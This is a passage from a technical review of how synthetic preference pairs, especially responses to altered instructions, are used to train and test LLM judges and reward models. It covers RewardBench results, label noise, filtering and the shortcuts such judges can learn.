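| Response pairs | Mixtral's | Probably the same, but the paper is inconsistent |

The name "Self-Taught" fits only from the second round on, because in the first round Llama learned to imitate Mixtral's reasoning.

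Wang and colleagues contradict themselves on whether they generated new response pairs in each round. In their overview, they construct the pairs before the loop, which consists only of collecting judgments and fine-tuning. But in the experiments section, they write that the previous round's model generated "synthetic preferences followed by judgments". In the same section, they name only Mixtral as the writer of the responses. In the discussion of limitations, they refer to the "first synthetic preferences", which implies there were later ones.

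A follow-up by an overlapping group at Meta supports the view that the pairs stayed the same. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) reused the responses from the Self-Taught Evaluator as a single set of 17,588 pairs, each with a different instruction. If the earlier project had made five generations of pairs, one would expect the paper to specify which generation it used.

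If the pairs stay fixed, any improvement after the first round must come from better judgments of the same pairs and from the additional pairs that a better judge can handle. If each round uses new pairs, the improvement could also come from a stronger model writing more convincing wrong answers.

### RewardBench scores by round

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in percent. For the last row, the researchers sampled 32 judgments of each test pair and used the most common verdict.

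| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Round 2 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 |
| Round 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 |
| Round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Round 5, 32 votes | 88.7 | 96.9 | 84.0 | 91.5 | 82.5 |

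The final judge outscored GPT-4 (84.3) and roughly matched Gemini 1.5 Pro (88.1). It also outscored Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which is almost six times its size and scored 83.7 without judge training.

The seed model's score of 75.4 includes the older preference datasets, but the trained judges' scores do not. Without those datasets, the seed model scores about 76, so the gain over five rounds is 12.3 points rather than 12.9. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came in the first round.

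Almost all the improvement was in two categories. The score on Chat Hard rose by 25.3 points and on Safety by 22.3, while Reasoning rose by 2.5 and Chat fell by 1.0. The final judge got about 115 more of the 456 Chat Hard pairs right than the seed did, and made three or four more mistakes on the 358 Chat pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training instructions may have focused the judge on harder cases and away from easy ones.

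After the first round, most of the improvement came from Chat Hard, which rose another 15.2 points. Safety rose 5.8 points, while Chat and Reasoning fell. About half of the Chat Hard pairs resemble the training data, but Wang and colleagues do not report a separate score for them, so it is unclear from their results how much of the gain came from those pairs.

The Reasoning score is surprisingly low for a judge trained only on instructions from a reasoning category. It peaked at 83.9 in the third round, then fell below its first-round level. The rejected response in a Reasoning test pair attempts the right problem but contains an error. A response to an altered instruction can be free of errors, so training on such responses gives a judge less practice at finding errors.

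Voting over 32 judgments instead of using one raised the overall score by only 0.4 points. Nearly all of this gain came from Reasoning, which rose by 1.5 points. Accuracy on Chat Hard fell slightly, so the judge probably made most of its remaining mistakes there consistently, and voting cannot correct consistent mistakes.

The final judge still had a position bias. It scored 91.1% when the chosen response came second and 85.5% when it came first, so it favored the second response despite the balanced training data. The 88.3% score is the average of the two. With five random orderings, the score varied between 88.3% and 88.9%. The gains of 0.2 and 0.6 points in the last two rounds are too small to be reliable on their own, but the steady rise in Chat Hard suggests the judge was still improving somewhat.

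On two tests that use human preferences, the gains were much smaller than on RewardBench.

### Comparison with human labels

Wang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with human preferences in place of altered instructions. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia of about 10,000 examples in which people rated responses on five qualities. To decide which of two responses was better, they combined the ratings into one score:

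0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

The response with the higher score became the chosen one. Because of the minus sign, the less wordy of two responses with otherwise equal ratings wins. The researchers then sampled judgments, filtered them by the label and fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct as before.

| Judge trained on HelpSteer2 | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
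|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Round 2 | 86.3 | 96.1 | 72.4 | 91.1 | 85.7 |
| Round 3 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
| Round 4 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

After one round, the judge trained on human labels scored higher, at 85.6 against 83.9. The judge trained on synthetic pairs led from the third round on and finished 1.3 points ahead. Its lead came mainly from Chat Hard, where it finished seven points ahead, while in Reasoning it finished about four points behind. The result would probably be less favorable to altered instructions on a benchmark without the LLMBar pairs.

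The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two datasets differ in instructions and size, and the judge trained on synthetic pairs had one more round of training. The experiment does show that a developer with no preference labels could reach about the same RewardBench score as one with a good human dataset.

Nvidia had already got better results from HelpSteer2 by training a reward model on it. That model also started from Llama 3 70B and scored 88.8, half a point above the Self-Taught Evaluator's score from a single judgment.

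Wang and colleagues tried two ways of combining human and synthetic data. In the first, they trained a judge on HelpSteer2 and used it, instead of Mixtral, to write the first judgments of the synthetic pairs. The judge trained on those judgments scored 87.0, about three points more than the judge from the standard first round. After a second round, the score fell to 86.6, compared with 86.0 for the standard method, so most of the advantage from the better initial judgments had disappeared.

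The second way was to mix the two datasets in a single round of training. Training on HelpSteer2 alone gave a score of 85.6, and training on synthetic data alone gave 83.5. Five mixtures scored between 83.3 and 85.8, with no clear pattern. The best results came from mixing five parts synthetic data with one part human data, and one part synthetic with two parts human. Two parts synthetic to one part human did slightly worse than either dataset alone. The best mixtures beat HelpSteer2 by only 0.2 points, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the two kinds of data complement each other.

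### The source of the instructions

The researchers also trained single-round judges on four sources of preference pairs. Only two of the sources used altered instructions.

| Source | How the researchers got the pairs | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model, for comparison | | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| WildChat, reasoning | Altered instructions | 83.5 | 97.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |
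| WildChat, coding | Altered instructions | 79.4 | 96.6 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem | 79.3 | 96.1 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | Human preferences between responses | 79.6 | 97.2 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |

The labels for the mathematics pairs also come from how the pairs were made, since a program can compare each final answer with the known solution. The safety pairs have human labels, so this row is not evidence about training without human labels. The comparison between reasoning and coding instructions is the fairest, because the researchers made both sets of pairs in the same way.

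Their results differed most on Chat Hard. Training on altered reasoning instructions raised accuracy there by 11.7 points, while training on altered coding instructions lowered it by 3.0. Even though half the category resembles the training data, whether the method improves a judge on Chat Hard evidently depends on which instructions the developer alters. LLMBar's instructions are mostly everyday requests in plain language, and a judge trained only on coding tasks may learn less about how answers to such requests stray from what was asked.

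Wang and colleagues conclude that each source generally helps with the related categories of RewardBench. The mathematics pairs gave the highest Reasoning score and the safety pairs gave the highest Safety score, which fits this conclusion. The coding pairs fit it less well, since they raised the Reasoning score by only 1.2 points even though Lambert and colleagues weight programming and mathematics equally in that score.

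All four sources, even school mathematics, which contains nothing about harmful requests, improved Safety by at least ten points. Much of the Safety gain may therefore come from learning to write judgments, whatever the pairs are about.

### Which model wrote the pairs and the judgments

Developers can use one model to write the responses and another to write the judgments that the new judge learns to imitate. Wang and colleagues tried three of the four ways to assign Mixtral and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to these two roles. In each case, they trained Llama for one round on the reasoning instructions.

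| Writer of the responses | Writer of the judgments | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Mixtral | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Llama | Llama | 81.4 | 97.2 | 66.0 | 85.0 | 77.5 |
| Mixtral | Llama | 80.0 | 97.5 | 70.0 | 72.8 | 79.4 |

The first row is the same as the first round of the main experiment. In the second, Llama wrote both the responses and the judgments it was trained on. The resulting model scored slightly lower than the seed on Reasoning but about five points higher overall, so the method worked without a second model.

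With Mixtral's responses, replacing Mixtral's judgments with Llama's lowered the overall score by 3.9 points. Most of this came from Safety, which fell 12.9 points, while Chat Hard rose by one point. The gain on Chat Hard hardly depended on which model wrote the judgments, which suggests that it came from the pairs. The Safety result is harder to explain. Llama's judgments led to a low Safety score with Mixtral's responses but a high one with Llama's own, so neither the responses nor the judgments can be the whole cause.

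Small differences between these experiments mean little. The paper reports overall scores of 83.5, 83.8 and 83.9 in different places for single-round judges trained on altered reasoning instructions. The caption for the mixing experiment also attributes the 83.5 to synthetic data from Llama, which doesn't match the 81.4 for Llama's data in the table above. The four-point gap between reasoning and coding instructions is more convincing than a gap of half a point. The evidence that altered instructions work better than directly degraded responses, which scored 80.7, falls between the two in strength, with a gap of about three points.

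### What the method needs to start with

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the seed model must already be a reasonable judge. If it never reaches the right verdict on a kind of pair, the filter removes every such pair and the next judge learns nothing from them. When it reaches the right verdict only by luck, its bad reasoning passes the filter and the next judge learns it. Llama-3-70B-Instruct already judged far better than chance, and Mixtral helped in the first round.

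People had also trained the seed model to follow instructions and respect human preferences before the experiment began. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats self-trained judges as an intermediate case because they remove preference labels from part of the process but often still need other human input. Many depend on human-written instructions, a human-designed judging format or a model that learned from human examples, and the Self-Taught Evaluator depends on all three.

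Wang and colleagues tested only judges with 70 billion parameters that compare two responses. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested smaller judges and judges that score one response at a time, using altered-instruction pairs from the same source. Wang and colleagues also did not study how much computation their method requires. A judge that writes out its reasoning needs more computation to run than a reward model that produces a single score, and each round of training requires hundreds of thousands of sampled judgments.

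Meta (2024) released a judge, the synthetic data and the code that October. The released judge differs from the one that earned the scores above because Meta trained it with direct preference optimization, a method that uses bad examples as well as good ones. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, told Reuters that the team hoped AI would eventually check its own work better than the average person could, according to KSL's *Meta releases AI model that can check other AI models' work*. The 2024 experiments are only weak evidence for that hope, because the last two rounds added less than a point to the overall score and the Reasoning score ended lower than it was after the first round.

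## How far to alter the instruction, and how close the wrong answer stays

In Wang and colleagues' method, Mixtral's output determines how close the altered instruction is to the original. If the change is large, the label is almost certainly correct, but a judge can reject the off-target response by its topic. A small change makes the two responses hard to tell apart, but the off-target response may then answer the original instruction just as well as the chosen one does.

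Developers can partly escape this trade-off between accurate labels and difficult comparisons. The label's accuracy depends on whether an answer to the altered instruction also satisfies the original, while the difficulty depends mostly on how alike the two responses look. Changing one word can make every correct answer to the new instruction wrong for the old one while the responses still look alike, whereas replacing half the words can leave the instruction's meaning unchanged.

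| Altered instruction | Risk of a wrong label | Difficulty for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| A random prompt from the same dataset | Very low | Usually low |
| A similar instruction found by search | Depends on the similarity limits | Varies widely |
| The original with a decisive phrase replaced | Low | High |
| A near-paraphrase of the original | High | Often no right answer |

### Answers to unrelated prompts

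Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, used the largest possible distance. They started with about 700,000 preference pairs and gave each prompt the responses to two other prompts, picked at random. Each prompt then had six responses, two of its own and four that answered something else. The researchers labeled the new pairs by two rules:

1. A prompt's own response beats a response to another prompt, even if it was the rejected one in the original data.
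2. Two responses to other prompts tie.

Six responses can form 15 pairs. One is the original pair, so each prompt gets 14 new ones. Eight of the new pairs have a winner and six are ties.

The aim was to stop the model from relying on features such as length and formatting. A long, neatly formatted response that is preferred under its own prompt is rejected under another, so the model cannot predict from the response alone whether it is the better one. About 60% of the chosen responses in the original data were longer than the rejected ones, and the lengths were much better balanced in the new training set.

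Most of the new pairs were too easy to be useful. To filter them, Liu and colleagues first trained a model on the original data to estimate the probability that the first of two responses was better. They ran it on a random half of the new pairs and kept those for which its estimate was off by at least 0.2. For example, if the first response was better, the correct probability was 1, so they dropped the pair if the model gave 0.95 and kept it if the model gave 0.7. The final training set had 2.4 million examples. About 1.7 million of these were new, roughly a third of the pairs they had tested.

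This kind of filter is safer here than in LLMBar or OffsetBias because a response to a random prompt is rarely a good answer to the original prompt, so there are few wrong labels the filter could keep.

On RewardBench, the new data raised accuracy on Chat Hard from 51.5% to 65.6% and on Safety from 78.5% to 83.9%. Chat fell by about one point and Reasoning by four, from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that misleading style is less of a problem in mathematics and code, so there was less to gain. The first labeling rule may also have lowered the Reasoning score, because it makes a flawed solution the winner whenever the other response is about something else. The model is therefore trained on many examples in which an incorrect solution is the right choice.

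The 14-point gain on Chat Hard is close to the 16 points that Park and colleagues' reward model gained from only 8,504 new pairs. The comparison is rough because the two projects started with different models and data, and most of the OffsetBias pairs had inserted errors. Still, the 14-point gain took about 200 times as many new examples, which is what one would expect if each distant pair teaches a model very little.

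Liu and colleagues also used their reward model to train chat models. These wrote shorter answers than chat models trained with the original reward model, averaging 1,723 characters compared with 2,416. They also had a higher win rate against GPT-4 on a test that corrects for length, at 52.5% compared with 33.5%. Without ties in the reward model's training data, the win rate was still 51.7%, so almost all of the improvement came from the pairs with an unrelated rejected response.

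Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, cite this approach as an example of coarse data augmentation. They also put pairs of answers under an irrelevant question, but label those pairs only as ties. For pairs with a winner, they have a language model raise or lower one quality of an existing answer, such as factual accuracy, and leave the rest unchanged. The two answers in these pairs are much closer to each other, but the method changes the answer instead of the instruction.

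### Searching within similarity limits

A developer who searches for a similar instruction can control how similar it is by setting a range of cosine similarity. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which appeared a month before LLMBar, paired instructions whose cosine similarity was between 0.75 and 0.9. Each instruction had its own human-preferred response, and a reward model passed if it scored that response above the other instruction's response. *It Takes Two* (2024) used a narrower range, 0.8 to 0.9, for the same kind of test.

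LLMBar's search set a maximum similarity but no minimum. If an instruction had no close match in the dataset, the search still returned a distant one, whereas Shen and colleagues would have left the instruction out. The limits don't transfer between projects because each embedding model has its own scale, so a similarity of 0.8 in one model may correspond to 0.9 in another.

Pairs within one range still differ greatly in quality. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the first instruction asks for the three primary colors in subtractive color models and the second asks for those in additive models. The answers are cyan, magenta and yellow for the first and red, green and blue for the second. The instructions differ in one important word, and neither answer is acceptable for the other instruction.

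In another example, from a dataset of paraphrased tweets, both tweets report that EJ Manuel is the first quarterback taken in the draft, and the second adds that it is the 2013 NFL draft. Both paraphrases report the same pick, and the second also mentions the NFL and the year. Either paraphrase would be reasonable for either tweet, so the label depends on a small difference in detail.

Three of the researchers answered 100 items, and their majority vote matched the label on 83% of them, averaged over four datasets, ranging from 78% for summaries to 89% for translations. Some of the mismatches must be human mistakes, but others probably come from pairs like the one about the draft. Reward models based on LLaMA-7B scored only 54%, so people could find the right answer to most of the items these models failed.

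Reviewing only the pairs that a strong model gets wrong is one way to find ambiguous ones. *Find the Intention of Instruction* (2024) describes a benchmark whose distractor instructions range from random to as similar as possible to the correct one. Its creators reviewed GPT-4o's failures by hand and replaced the ambiguous distractors, after which GPT-4o scored 99.5%. This takes far less work than reading every pair, but it misses any pair where the strong model agrees with a wrong label.

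### What the alteration changes

A similarity score doesn't show whether the changed words matter to the answer. The pairs that Zeng and colleagues published from LLMBar show several kinds of change:

| What changes | Original instruction | Altered instruction | Does a good answer to the altered instruction fail the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Improve a sentence about access to healthcare | Improve a sentence about access to education | Yes |
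| Number | A puzzle about being twice as old as a sister | A puzzle about being half as old as a brother | Usually |
| Task | Start a conversation with a stranger | End one politely | Yes |
| Constraint | Find the surface area of a cube with side 4 | Explain how to find the surface area of a cube | Partly |
| Polarity | "What can you do for me?" | "What can't you do for me?" | Yes |
| Wording only | Why people feel remorse over immoral actions | Why people feel guilt over unethical behavior | No |

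The categories overlap. Changing "smaller fish to fry" to "bigger fish to fry" swaps a word for its opposite, as a change of polarity does, but also replaces the phrase the user wants explained.

Changing a number can make a problem impossible. In the original age puzzle, the speaker was 14 when the sister was 7, so the speaker is 21 when the sister is 14. In GPT-4's version, the speaker was 14 and half as old as a brother, who must have been 28. The puzzle then asks how old the speaker is now that the brother is 14, but the brother was 14 when the speaker was born. A model might give almost any number in response, and if it gives 21, the off-target response is correct for the original puzzle.

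Constraints need the most care. If the altered instruction adds a constraint, a good answer to it usually satisfies the original too. A poem about a goldfish that avoids the letter e is still a poem about a goldfish. If the alteration removes a constraint, the response may still meet that constraint by accident, and then it doesn't fail the original instruction. The safest change is to replace a constraint with one that conflicts with it. For example, a request for a poem in which every sentence starts with g could become a request for one in which every sentence starts with b.

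The remorse pair fails for a different reason: GPT-4 replaced almost every important word and hardly changed the question.

GPT-4's alterations were less varied than the neighboring instructions found by search. This lack of variety matters more in training than in testing, because a judge trained only on swapped phrases might learn to check whether the response repeats the instruction's main phrase. A developer who uses a model to write the alterations could get more variety by asking for each kind of change in turn.

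### The percentage example

The only pair printed in *Self-Taught Evaluators* shows how close a wrong answer can get. The user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both responses use the same formula and reach the same result:

(16,200 − 12,000) / 12,000 × 100 = 35%

Response A calls the result the percentage difference, while response B calls it the percentage increase from 12,000 to 16,200. Response A starts each line of the formula with "Percentage Difference", and response B starts it with "Percentage Calculation". The layout is the same. Not counting articles, each response has 76 words and numbers, 64 of which also appear in the other.

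The judge gives both responses full marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity and use of the formula. On the fifth criterion, understanding of context, it gives A four points out of five and B three, because it rates "percentage calculation" as less precise, so A wins by 24 points to 23. Response A is presumably the chosen response, since the paper prints this verdict as an example of training data.

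The label is hard to defend. The formula calculates an increase relative to the smaller number, so response B's term for the result is more exact. "Percentage difference" can also mean the difference divided by the average of the two numbers, which gives 4,200 / 14,100, or about 30%, and by that definition both responses are wrong. The best answer might have explained the ambiguity, but for most users the two responses are equally useful.

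A judge can still learn from this pair to prefer the response that repeats the user's words. That rule has little to do with quality, but it works on many altered-instruction pairs because the chosen response usually uses the instruction's terms and the off-target response uses slightly different ones.

Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, tested selecting responses by how many words they share with the instruction. On a test of instruction following, the response selected this way from 16 was right 52.3% of the time, compared with 54.0% when there was only one response. A judge that learned only to match words would not help on such a test.

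One example cannot show how common such pairs are. *Self-Taught Evaluators* contains no figures for the similarity, word overlap or relative length of its pairs. Meta released the synthetic data, so other researchers could measure all three.

### When the writer sees the chosen answer

The two responses about percentages are probably so alike because Mixtral saw the chosen answer when it wrote the rejected one. If the model copies the chosen answer's length and layout, a judge cannot learn from the pair to favor long answers or bulleted lists. But equal lengths do not correct a bias that the judge already has. The more attractive rejected responses in OffsetBias were meant to correct such biases.

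A writer that sees the chosen answer can also copy too much of its content. Meta's prompt required a good answer to the altered instruction that would be a bad answer to the original. When both instructions ask for the same calculation, the writer cannot honestly produce such an answer. It can either insert an error or make a superficial change, and in the percentage example it changed the terms.

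Copying may also leave awkward wording. "Percentage Calculation" is an odd name for a result and looks like a replacement for "Percentage Difference". Mixtral wrote the chosen response without seeing another answer, then adapted it to produce the rejected one, so unnatural replacements would appear mainly in rejected responses. A judge could learn to notice them without reading the instruction.

A developer could test for this by hiding the instruction and checking how often a trained judge still picks the chosen response. If the pairs are well made, the judge should do little better than chance. Xu and colleagues did something similar when they removed the mathematics problems from a reward model's input. Wang and colleagues at Meta did not compare their prompt with one that hides the chosen answer, so it is unclear whether showing that answer helps or harms the judge overall.

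### Why rejection sampling removes few wrong labels

Meta's filter removes a mislabeled pair only if all 15 sampled judgments contradict the label. The table shows how many wrong labels remain if 10% of pairs start out mislabeled and every correctly labeled pair passes the filter. These assumptions are illustrative, since nobody has published the true error rate of Meta's pairs.

| How often the judge sides with a wrong label | Mislabeled pairs that survive | Share of kept pairs that are mislabeled |
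|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 54% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 79% | 8.1% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 10% |

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs are mislabeled. With a judge that sides with a wrong label 10% of the time, 79 of the mislabeled pairs survive the filter along with the 900 sound ones. The share of wrong labels falls only from 10% to about 8% (79 of 979).

The calculation also assumes that the judge makes this mistake equally often on every mislabeled pair. If the judge never makes the mistake on half of these pairs and makes it 20% of the time on the other half, the average is still 10%, but only about 48% of the mislabeled pairs pass the filter. Real judges probably vary in this way, so the filter may work somewhat better than the table suggests.

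For near-paraphrases, however, the last row of the table is the most relevant. When two responses are equally good, a judge has no reason to prefer either and may choose each about half the time, in which case almost every such pair passes the filter. The filter works best on obvious labeling mistakes, but small alterations mostly produce pairs with no clear winner.

A stricter rule would keep a pair only if at least 8 of the 15 verdicts match the label. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, about 3 in 100,000 mislabeled pairs would pass. But the rule would also remove many hard pairs with correct labels, which are the most useful for training. If the judge gets such a pair right 30% of the time, it has a 99.5% chance of passing Meta's filter but only a 5% chance of passing the stricter one.

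Wrong labels do less damage in training than in a test. Land and Bikel (2026) note in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that pairs with no clear winner may still be usable for training because the noise averages out over many examples. But the noise averages out only if the errors are random. When the off-target response's only fault is that it uses different terms from the user, every such pair pushes the judge toward favoring responses that repeat the user's words.

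### Measuring closeness

Researchers can measure how close a pair is by comparing the two instructions, comparing the two responses or testing judges on the pair, but none of these methods gives a complete measure.

Embedding similarity compares meanings, but it can miss a change in one important detail. Wang, Brahman and colleagues give the example of "New York City" and "Los Angeles", which have similar embeddings because both are large American cities. An answer about one is useless to someone who asked about the other.

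A method called FLIP reverses the altered-instruction idea. A language model reads only the response and guesses which instruction it answers. A program then scores the response by how similar the guess is to the real instruction. If the response is off-target, the model should guess something like the altered instruction, which gives a low score.

The researchers tried several ways of comparing the guessed instruction with the real one, including embeddings and word overlap. They measured word overlap with the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of words in the guess that appear in the real instruction and the share of words in the real instruction that appear in the guess. On four parts of RewardBench 2, where random choice scores 25%, FLIP averaged 37.4% with F1 and 27.7% with the similarity of whole-instruction embeddings. Word overlap was better at detecting that a name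 or a condition had changed.

Word overlap has the opposite weakness. With the same formula, the two questions about fish to fry have an F1 score of 0.88, the two about conversations with strangers 0.82, and the two about remorse and guilt 0.56. By this measure, the remorse pair is the furthest apart, although it is the only pair whose two questions mean the same thing. Using both measures could help, because a pair of instructions with similar embeddings but few shared words is likely to be a paraphrase, which a developer could set aside for checking.

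The ratio of the two responses' lengths is easy to calculate and shows whether length might influence the verdict. Park and colleagues grouped LLMBar's pairs by this ratio and tested a judge they had trained on existing preference data. Length bias became noticeable when the bad response was more than twice as long as the good one. They therefore kept the ratio below two in test pairs meant to measure other biases.

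Judges' accuracy is the most direct measure of difficulty, but it depends on the judge. Wang, Brahman and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose models with at most 8 billion parameters on the 495 prompts in Focus, the part of RewardBench 2 with off-target responses. With the best of three judging prompts, the models averaged 27.3%, barely better than guessing. Counting only answers in a valid format raised the average to 40.8%. With FLIP, the same models averaged 59.6% over all answers.

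The same items are easy for trained reward models. Malik and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scored 97.6% on Focus, compared with 86.2% for Claude Opus 4 and 80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In mathematics, however, Gemini scored 89.8% and the small reward model 63.9%. A small model can evidently learn to detect off-target responses without becoming a good judge of everything else.

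Low accuracy can also mean that the labels are wrong. Malik and colleagues manually checked their method for creating the Focus responses, but they didn't check every item. Several reward models score above 95%, which suggests that few labels are wrong, since a model that judges well would disagree with a wrong label. But a high score can be misleading if the model has seen the test data. Land and Bikel identified wrong labels across several benchmarks and found that the reward model with the highest Focus score in Malik and colleagues' results agreed with 78% of those labels, compared with 38% for similar models.

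Land and Bikel separate hard items from mislabeled ones by comparing weak and strong models. On a hard item with a correct label, stronger models agree with the label more often. On a mislabeled item, they agree with it less often. The researchers describe the probability that a model with ability θ agrees with an item's label as

c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The value c is the agreement expected from a very weak model, and d is the agreement expected from an extremely strong one. For each item, the researchers fit the formula once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, the label is probably wrong.

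They applied this to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench and RewardBench 2. GPT-5.4, the referee, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabeled. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label worked almost as well, at 91.5%. Wrong labels most often came from how the benchmark was constructed, including rules that label a response by whether it fits the topic.

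Developers could check altered-instruction training pairs in the same way. This would be more reliable than asking a weak judge 15 times, but it would require strong judges, and part of the method's appeal is that it works without them.

### Whether closer pairs train better models

Each project described so far used its own distance, models and data, so their results don't show which distance is best. Later work at Meta by Whitehouse and colleagues doesn't settle this either, because it reused the existing WildChat pairs.

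*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) provides a cleaner experiment. It describes how to train embedding models to place texts together when they express the same opinion, even if the wording differs. Each training example has a starting text, a match that keeps its opinion and a distractor that doesn't. The researchers made close distractors by keeping most of the wording and reversing the opinion. Word overlap with the starting text was 70% for the close distractors and 12% for the distant ones. Overlap here is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined.

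| Matches in training | Distractors in training | Accuracy on hard test examples | Accuracy on 11 ordinary datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | Close | 79.9% | 68.5% |
| Similar wording | Close | 78.9% | 66.8% |
| New wording | Distant | 74.1% | 66.0% |

When the matches used new wording, replacing distant distractors with close ones raised accuracy by 5.8 points on the hard examples and 2.5 points on the ordinary datasets. The larger gain is unsurprising because the hard test examples resemble the training data. The gain on the ordinary datasets is better evidence that close distractors help more generally.

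Matches in new wording also helped, adding 1.7 points on the ordinary datasets when distractors were close in both cases. The equivalent for a judge would be a chosen response that answers the instruction in different words, paired with an off-target response that repeats many of the instruction's words. In the percentage example, only the chosen response repeated the user's phrase, so a judge could get the pair right by matching words.

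## Altering the instruction compared with degrading the answer directly

A developer can also keep the original instruction and degrade the answer directly. This avoids having to find an altered instruction that differs from the original by the right amount. However, models are surprisingly bad at making mistakes on purpose, and a judge can often recognize a deliberate mistake without reading the instruction.

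### Asking a model for a bad answer

When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for deliberately bad answers to build the GPTOut group of LLMBar, most of the answers were either correct or obviously wrong. Answering an altered instruction is easier for a model because it only has to write a good answer, which becomes wrong when the developer pairs it with the original instruction.

The off-target responses in LLMBar were also more deceptive. The table shows the accuracy of two public reward models, where guessing would score 50%.

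| Group | Rejected response | Trained on models' labels | Trained on people's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | Off-target | 17.9 | 38.1 |
| GPTInst | Off-target | 20.7 | 30.4 |
| GPTOut | Directly degraded | 59.6 | 51.1 |

Both reward models usually preferred the off-target response to the correct one. On GPTOut they did little better than guessing: one got 28 of the 47 pairs right and the other got 24.

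The two kinds of pair also seem to test different abilities. Adding rules about following the instruction to GPT-4's prompt raised its accuracy from 76.6% to 86.4% on GPTInst, where the rejected response answers a different question. On GPTOut, where the rejected response answers the right question but contains a mistake, accuracy rose only from 76.6% to 77.7%, or one more correct judgment out of 94. Zeng and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage on GPTOut because it wrote the rejected responses.

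More specific requests for bad answers work better. For their error-insertion method, Park and colleagues chose five kinds of error:

- a wrong fact
- an incomplete response
- irrelevant additions
- the omission of something necessary
- a departure from the instruction

Each kind had its own prompt, with one worked example. In the example of a wrong fact, the request is to describe a type of bird, and the response is an ordinary paragraph about the kookaburra, an Australian bird, except that it says the bird is native to Korea. The model had to explain why its response would look correct but be wrong before writing it. GPT-4 wrote 4,398 of the rejected responses that remained after filtering, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote 1,044. The chosen responses were existing answers from the source datasets.

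Finally, GPT-4 checked whether each bad response was incorrect, and the researchers discarded those that had turned out right by accident. This check makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes some responses whose mistakes are too subtle for GPT-4 to detect. In the off-topic method, GPT-4 only had to decide whether two instructions were for the same task, which is usually easier than finding a mistake in a long answer.

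### What a judge can see without the instruction

Anyone who knows where kookaburras live can reject the paragraph about them without knowing what the user asked. A judge trained on many such pairs gets useful practice at checking facts but little at comparing a response with the instruction. Other inserted errors do require the instruction. A judge often needs it to notice an omission and always needs it to notice a departure from what the user asked.

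An off-target response can be free of mistakes. Without seeing the instruction, a judge has no sound reason to choose between the energy list and the water list from the first section.

GPT-4 wrote every rejected response in Park and colleagues' off-target pairs, so a judge trained only on these pairs could learn to reject whatever sounds like GPT-4. Altering the instruction therefore does not guarantee that a judge has to read it. Adding each comparison in reverse, with the altered instruction as the prompt and the GPT-4 response preferred, would remove this shortcut.

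### The mirrored pair

Let x be the original instruction and y its answer, and let x′ be the altered instruction and y′ its answer. The usual training pair uses x, with y chosen and y′ rejected. The mirrored pair uses x′, with y′ chosen and y rejected. In the energy example, the mirrored pair's instruction is to give ways to save water, and the water list is the chosen answer.

Suppose the training data contain both pairs. A scorer that ignores the instruction gives y the same score s(y) in both pairs, and gives y′ the same score s(y′). There are three possibilities:

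1. If s(y) is higher, the scorer is right under x and wrong under x′.
2. If s(y′) is higher, it is wrong under x and right under x′.
3. If the scores are equal, it has to guess, and it is right half the time on average.

A scorer that ignores the instruction and gives the two responses unequal scores gets exactly one of the two pairs right. Choosing at random does no better. If the scorer picks response y with probability p, it is right with probability p under the original instruction x and 1 − p under the altered instruction x′, which average 1/2. Length, tone and a particular model's style cannot help, because any feature that favors the right response in one pair favors the wrong response in the other.

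The usual training formula for reward models leads to the same conclusion. Let d = s(y) − s(y′) be the gap between the scores. For a scorer that ignores the instruction, the average loss over the two pairs is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

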